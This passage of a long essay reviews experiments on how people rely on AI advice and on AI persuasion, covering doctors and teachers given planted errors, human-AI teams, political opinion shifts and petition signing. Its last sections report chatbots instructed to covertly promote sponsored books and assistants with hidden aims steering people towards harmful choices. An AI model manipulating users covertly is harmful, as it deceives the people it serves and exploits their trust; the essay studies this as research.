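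The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. The investors got advice once and had to predict another person's choice, whereas the people judging faces made 80 judgments with the evidence in front of them. People may give an AI's label more weight when they have less evidence of their own.

### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Other experiments have found that people trust algorithms too little. *Algorithm aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans. By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from a person. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, by Fu and Hanaki (2024), reviews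 these studies and several that try to reconcile them.

The type of task is one of the main factors. People are more averse to algorithms on tasks they see as subjective than on tasks they see as objective, according to work by Castelo and colleagues (2019) described in the review. That fits the experiments with planted errors, since puzzles, film details and emissions figures all have definite answers.

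People's reliance on an algorithm also depends on whether they find out about its mistakes. Beck and colleagues' participants treated the later figures in much the same way whether the first three had been right or wrong. Nobody told them which figures were wrong, and some probably didn't notice, so this result may not contradict Dietvorst and colleagues. When Shaw and Nave told people whether their answers were right and paid them for accuracy, participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so they may have little chance to develop an aversion.

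People also compare an AI with other possible advisers. In an experiment by Fu and Hanaki, students estimated how much of a news article had been written by an AI rather than a person. They gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight than those of other students. They gave linguistic experts' estimates less weight than ChatGPT's in the main experiment but more in a later one. The researchers attribute this reversal to changing beliefs about how well AI detects AI-written text.

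People rely on an algorithm more if they may adjust its advice slightly, so control over the final decision can reduce aversion to algorithms. But the same review cites an experiment in which more control led people to rely too much on a poor algorithm. This matters for chatbots, because their users can nearly always edit or reject the output.

Experience with AI seems to affect reliance on it unevenly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with help from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that beginners know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise an AI's limits.

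If so, familiarity could increase over-reliance before reducing it. But the researchers did not assign experience at random, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ in education or interest in the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. This suggests that training in decision-making helps, though people who choose and get into a military academy differ from the public in other ways.

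Attitudes to AI predicted performance more consistently. Pearson and colleagues found that, among people who received AI guidance, those who viewed AI more favourably were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who received human guidance, trust in other people had no such effect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about attitudes. The AI guidance in both experiments was often wrong, which favoured sceptics. If the AI had been right 98% of the time, the sceptics' tendency to reject its figures would have made them less accurate.

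People can be averse to AI advice and still over-rely on it. Someone can prefer a human adviser when offered a choice, yet accept a chatbot's answer because it's the only one available. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economics experiments from 2020 to 2026, also finds that people underuse helpful AI in some settings and over-rely on poor AI in others.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

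Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know that, so Guo and colleagues' objection to judging reliance by how each case turned out applies.

When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. So a participant who expected a chatbot to be right about films more than half the time should have used its answer instead of saying "I don't know". That expectation had some basis. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the Italian comedy but were often right on the others. When no money was at stake, a wrong answer cost nothing, so participants had even less reason to decline.

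This defence works better for the decision to answer than for giving up a right answer. A person who clearly remembered a uniform as red and white should have needed more than one unsupported reply to change their mind. But someone who was only 55% sure, and believed the chatbot was right 80% of the time, would have been sensible to switch.

In another experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), much of the harm seems to have come from participants' mistaken beliefs about the AI's quality. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing it was poor, they detected the truth less often than they could have alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how good the adviser was. They could evidently resist bad advice, and had followed it partly because they expected AI to be good at the task.

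The puzzles are better evidence of carelessness, because anyone can check the price of the ball in a few seconds by adding two numbers. Even so, people who skip the check aren't always being unreasonable. If checking reliably finds any error, it is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot's answers about leases are wrong 5% of the time, and reading the lease properly takes an hour that the tenant values at £20. Checking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than £400. A tenant about to commit to a year's rent should read the lease, but one who wants to know whether the landlord has to repaint the hall probably needn't bother. The same person can therefore follow a chatbot blindly on most questions and still make good decisions, provided they recognise the questions where a mistake would be expensive.

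### From planted errors to everyday use

Experiments with planted errors can measure the effect of a wrong answer, but not how often people receive one. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to get simple puzzles wrong. If people behaved as they did in Study 1 and the chatbot was right 95% of the time, their average accuracy would be 69%, compared with 45.8% without it. Its right answers would add 23.9 percentage points and its wrong ones would subtract 0.7. Someone who consulted it on every puzzle and always followed it would score 95%, so people would lose more accuracy by not consulting it than by following its wrong answers.

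However, people would probably behave differently in daily use. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulations, people whose aid performed at a constant level missed most of its failures, and a chatbot that is nearly always right gives its users little practice in finding mistakes. Each wrong answer could therefore do more damage than in these experiments, even though wrong answers would be rarer.

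Experimenters also choose errors with a known correction, and often ones that a careful person could catch. People caught 82% of the swapped digits but 31% of the emissions figures that broke a reporting rule. The errors that remain in a good model's output are more likely to resemble the emissions figures than the swapped digits.

Participants may also be more trusting because they assume that researchers would give them a tool that works. Most have little to lose, and they can't always check the AI's advice elsewhere. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, whereas the tenant can phone a housing charity or ask a friend. Each experiment also lasted a single sitting, too short to show whether people learn to spot an AI's errors or lose the skill to do so.

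Finally, people outside the laboratory choose what to ask, and many of their questions have no right answer that an experimenter could replace with a wrong one. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports that people readily followed a chatbot's advice about personal issues, but that doing so improved their well-being no more than casual conversation did. Counting wrong answers would not have shown either result.

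## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Unlike most participants in the experiments with puzzles, films and faces, doctors and teachers have special knowledge of their field that they can use to check an AI's answer. Experience helps them catch mistakes, but professionals still accept a lot of wrong advice, and they also reject advice that would have improved their work.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The ratings used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

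| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They were also slightly more accurate when it was right, so they weren't simply more suspicious of the AI. But their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Radiologists at all three experience levels also under-relied on the AI, misrating about a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI had given the right answer.

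The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so if right suggestions helped, the 37-point difference overstates the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

### Doctors trained to question AI

Training doctors to evaluate a model's output seems an obvious protection against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers.

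In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. The doctors could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

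According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing evidence for and against each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
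|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Each group had only 22 doctors, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the reasoning score runs from a loss of 8.3 points to 19.7. Even a loss of 8.3 points is substantial, and because the researchers assigned the advice at random, its content must have caused most or all of the difference. Professional judgments therefore depend on the content of an AI's output, at least in experiments.

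The averages cover all six patients, but only three cases came with errors. If those errors did not affect doctors' scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each case with errors. At that rate, a model that made such errors in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by 1.4 points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was optional and that about 70% of the doctors in each group did so. The 14-point loss is therefore the effect of offering doctors flawed advice, whether or not they read it. If the doctors who never consulted the model lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points on each flawed case. Comparing the two sets of doctors directly can't measure this loss, because doctors who were unsure of a diagnosis may have been more likely to consult the model.

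Making the tool optional did not protect the doctors as a group from its errors, because most chose to use it and the errors did not noticeably discourage them. An AI system's mistakes are therefore likely to affect diagnoses even in hospitals that let doctors ignore it.

Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial shows that the course was not enough to prevent over-reliance, but not whether the course reduced it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so doctors who received wrong AI advice in half their cases may have done worse than they would have alone, or about the same.

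### How advice overturns a correct judgment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. All the experts judged the images twice, at least two weeks apart, first alone and then with an AI's estimate on the screen.

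The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts moved their answer across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in their review of older systems. But the 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. The share must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

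The AI probably didn't cause all 38, though. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and an expert who says 24% one week might say 27% a fortnight later without any advice. Nobody did the second round without the AI, so the experiment can't separate the AI's effect from this ordinary variation. The same applies to the 29 corrections.

The experts' average error still fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. An estimate that moves closer to the truth reduces average error even if it stays on the same side of the 25% threshold, where it makes no difference to the 25% test. An AI can therefore reduce average error and still produce mistakes where they matter most, since an expert who puts a sample on the wrong side of the threshold may send it for a test that will miss a mutation.

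Experts could make such a mistake without accepting the AI's figure. The study also measured *anchoring*, the tendency for a figure that someone has seen to pull their own estimate towards it. On average, and leaving out a constant term, the final estimates followed this formula:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose an expert's first estimate of the share of tumour cells is 20%, which is correct, and the AI's estimate is 40%. The formula gives a final estimate of about 29%. The expert has rejected the AI's answer as much too high, but the final estimate is still above 25% when the correct share is below it.

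The experts gave the AI's estimates nearly half the weight, even though those estimates were highly accurate on only about half of the images. They still moved toward the AI's advice when it was worse than their own first estimate, though by less.

Under the ten-second limit, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 reversals both with and without the limit, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth with it (27.8 points compared with 19.4). With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. Experts with more years in the job gave the AI less weight, which protects them from its errors but could also mean they benefit less from its better estimates.

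### Teachers and harsh grades

A professional who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI might also have accepted it from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, a far larger sample than in the medical experiments. Each teacher graded one exercise with five answers. A list marked every answer as right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

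The teachers also saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was too harsh for some, whose exercise deserved 8, and too lenient for the others, whose exercise deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a human colleague or to an AI system.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion three points too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
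| Suggestion three points too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were further from the fair grade if the suggestion was labeled as coming from AI rather than from a colleague. Goulas et al. estimate the difference at 0.3 points after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, which is 22% of the distance from the fair grade under the colleague label. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

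The AI label therefore had a real but small effect, and only in one direction. Teachers were 1.4 points off even when they thought a colleague had suggested the harsh grade, so most of their error had little to do with AI. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so some of the error may not have come from the suggestion either.

The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree and those less confident with technology. These comparisons are tentative because the ranges of uncertainty for some groups overlap, but they don't support the idea that well-educated, technically confident staff are best at catching an AI's mistakes.

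Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. They estimate that beliefs about the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect. That explanation is shaky because teachers answered the questions about ability after grading and may have been justifying what they had done. Teachers also rated human graders as more able than AI in both situations. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, so their general opinion of it did not reliably predict what they did with a particular grade.

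### Good advice that experts waste

Professionals can also get too little from an AI that performs better than they do. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray.

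The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, while giving them the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own probability estimates towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Their diagnoses got better when its estimates were very confident and worse when its estimates were uncertain. The AI also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure themselves and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

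Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Treating the AI's reading as independent when it isn't means counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the probability of a condition is 50% before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the probability to 70%, and the AI's estimate is also 70%. If the two readings were independent, each would multiply the odds by 7/3, giving odds of 49 to 9 and a probability of about 84%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and the radiologist should stay at 70%.

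In the study's model, radiologists who give the AI too little weight still benefit from it, though less than they could, whereas double counting can leave them worse off than if they had no AI. Distrust doesn't seem to be the main cause of either mistake, since only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

Combining the AI with a radiologist could have improved accuracy only modestly, from 0.85 for the AI alone to 0.88 for an ideal combination. These figures are the chance that a patient with a condition would get a higher score than one without it. The researchers used the pooled opinion of five chest specialists to decide who had a condition, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

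Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate, unless radiologists can learn to combine that estimate properly with their own judgment. Sending cases to the AI alone would remove the radiologist's judgment from those diagnoses, but another doctor would still have to act on them.

Language models have produced a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

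Those doctors missed most of the possible improvement. They may have rejected good answers, or they may have asked vaguer questions than the researchers did and received worse answers. NEJM Clinician reported that in a later trial of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it on five complex cases that involved choosing tests and treatments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* calls that improvement modest and suggests that training in AI may increase it. If so, the kind of course that failed to protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study from bad advice might still help doctors use good advice.

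### Teams compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

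The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems, so these losses came from people failing to use the better AI's advice well.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

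| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. It helped people a lot with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by copying its answer every time. With the birds, people knew enough to recognise many of its mistakes, and its answers evidently helped them correct some of their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

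The participants' expertise made no significant difference across the 106 experiments. This is weak evidence, because doctors worked on medical cases while other people worked on easier or unrelated tasks. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference either. Results were better when people created something, such as text or images, than when they chose between fixed options, although the gain for creative tasks could be due to chance.

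Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. It suggests that doctors may also lose skill by relying on AI, as endoscopists may have in a colonoscopy study.

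### How one expert can make both mistakes

Over-reliance and under-reliance sound like opposite faults, one cured by less trust and the other by more. But someone who can't tell right advice from wrong will commit both. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI on 100 scans, and the AI is right on 60 of them. The radiologist's results depend on which suggestions they follow:

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct answers |
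|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half of the advice at random | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Follows three-quarters of the advice at random | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| Follows three-quarters of the right advice and a quarter of the wrong | 10 | 15 | 75 |

Trusting the AI more raises the score by only 5, because the radiologist rejects 15 fewer right suggestions but accepts 10 more wrong ones. Telling right suggestions from wrong ones raises it by 25 and reduces both kinds of error.

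The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had some of this ability, since they did better than their juniors whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong. The pathologists showed little of it when they changed their answers across the 25% line to agree with the AI, because 38 of those 67 changes were mistakes. Second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a classroom exercise with a chatbot, could not reliably tell whether its influence was helping or harming them.

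Expertise protects people mainly when it lets them recognise a particular piece of bad advice. General confidence in their own judgment helps less, because it also leads them to reject good advice. The protection also depends on how their skill compares with the AI's. A radiologist who reads X-rays better than the system can often correct it, but one who reads them worse needs some other advantage, such as knowing that the patient has had a cough for three weeks.

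### Evidence from real patients

The experts in these experiments couldn't harm anybody, because the cases were fictitious, anonymous or already closed. Doctors treating a patient might check an AI's advice more carefully, or they might check it less because they have less time or are more tired. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in advice about real patients, so they have to study over-reliance in other ways.

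*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in working clinics, in which some doctors received assessments from a chatbot. A statistical classifier could distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot barely better than chance, and the diagnoses, tests and treatments in the two sets of notes did not differ significantly. The notes should have looked different if the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into them.

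This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against over-reliance, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctors would have written without it. A few harmful errors among many ordinary cases would be hard to detect this way.

*Black Box Warning* describes an older study of automated heart-trace readings that found direct harm to patients. In the cases studied, the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors were free to overrule it, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for it. These doctors still caught a larger share of the computer's mistakes than even the very experienced radiologists did with the mammograms.

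## Experiments on persuasion by AI

In the earlier experiments, the AI's suggestions were supposed to help doctors and teachers find the right answer. In experiments on persuasion, researchers instead have the AI try to change what somebody thinks or does.

An AI informs people when it gives them information without trying to lead them to a particular belief or action. It persuades them when it openly gives them reasons to believe or do something. It manipulates them when it covertly steers them towards a hidden goal, often by exploiting their biases or emotions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion from manipulation in much the same way.

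Suppose the tenant's chatbot belongs to the letting agency. If it lists the good and bad points of the lease, it informs the tenant. If it makes clear that it works for the agency and argues for signing, it tries to persuade the tenant. If it poses as a neutral adviser and plays down the odd break clause because the agency wants the flat let by Friday, it manipulates the tenant. Everything it says could be true in all three cases, so the tenant could not tell them apart by checking the facts.

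### Political opinions

Two large sets of experiments on political persuasion came out in December 2025, one in Science and the other in Nature. The Science paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), draws on 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told each model which side to argue for. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

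The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more by talking to people than by giving them a 200-word message to read. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model or on how long people talk to it.

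For the Nature paper, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate, and they knew it would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results for more than 2,300 Americans who took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts that researchers had tested in the previous two elections. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

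The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Americans may have had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris. A ten-point move on a scale doesn't necessarily change anyone's vote. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, said that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

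### What made the AI more persuasive

The British experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
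| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.5 |

Personalisation had the smallest effect, although it is the technique people worry about most. Moral appeals and a method canvassers use to draw out people's own experiences worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of checkable claims it made, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Lin and colleagues similarly found that their chatbots became far less persuasive when they were not allowed to use facts.

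*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people in which detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also changed beliefs, but fewer people switched sides after reading them.

The extra claims were often wrong. Across all the British conversations, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when the model was told to argue from facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) would be inaccurate. The average version makes about six claims, of which 16% (about one) are inaccurate.

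Models do not seem to persuade people by making false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more factual claims runs out of true ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that this happened even though the researchers had told the chatbots to remain factual.

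Automation bias alone does not explain these results. Waldron describes another experiment in which a chatbot's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so much of the effect must have come from the arguments themselves.

### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, AI was not clearly more persuasive than people. Huang and Wang's 2023 review of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and people were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour.

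*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

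| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

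The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests the AI had no special insight into people's minds. The AI might have little or no advantage in spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

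The rules also held the human persuaders back a little by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing before the other person had replied. A real campaigner could do both. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

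### From opinions to actions

A changed rating has no effect outside the survey unless the person later acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured what people did in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a petition website and agree to receive updates. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling.

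The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition, but only by about 8p on average.

These experiments are some of the best evidence that AI can act through people, because the researchers assigned the conversations at random and observed whether people actually signed. The signing is a very small example of what Hinton warned about when he said AI could get people to pull levers. But the control group received no appeal, so the experiments do not show how many people would have signed after reading a leaflet or talking to a volunteer.

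The fundraising experiment in the study of human persuaders compared AI with the usual alternative, professional fundraisers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3p more on average, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6p more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

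The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment.

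Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. One explanation is that the AI changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who did. For example, a person who has always opposed factory farming can sign a petition about pigs without changing their mind.

The evidence for a complete separation between attitudes and signing is weaker than the low correlations suggest. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to explain. The correlations compare strategies, not individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign.

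Even so, the result matters for the claim that AI acts mainly through people, because that claim is about what people do and most persuasion experiments measure what they think. Large shifts in opinion could overstate AI's influence if few people act on their new views. The experiments could also understate it, because they miss people who already agreed and needed only encouragement to act.

### Hidden aims

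In all of these experiments, the AI argued for a position that the participant could recognise and reject. A shopping assistant can steer people without arguing for a position they can recognise. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a large online catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

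| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

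What the chatbot wrote about the sponsored books made a large difference, while placing them first made little. The warning and labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Fewer than one person in four noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books without a warning, and about one in seven noticed when it also tried to hide the promotion. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but the chatbot still sold far more sponsored books than the search engine did.

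Participants did not lose much in this experiment. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably as good as the others on average. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, people who had talked to a chatbot that promoted sponsored books were about as likely as other participants to keep their book. Learning which books were sponsored made only about 5% of them change their minds. A real shop would promote whatever earned it the most, which could be worse for the customer.

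Sabour and colleagues tested assistants that steered people towards harmful choices. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal problems, each with one good option and three bad ones. In the money cases, participants moved to a bad option about 60% of the time after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim. With a neutral assistant, they did so 28% or 36% of the time (the paper gives both figures). In the personal cases, the rates were 42% with the hidden-aim assistant and 13% with the neutral one.

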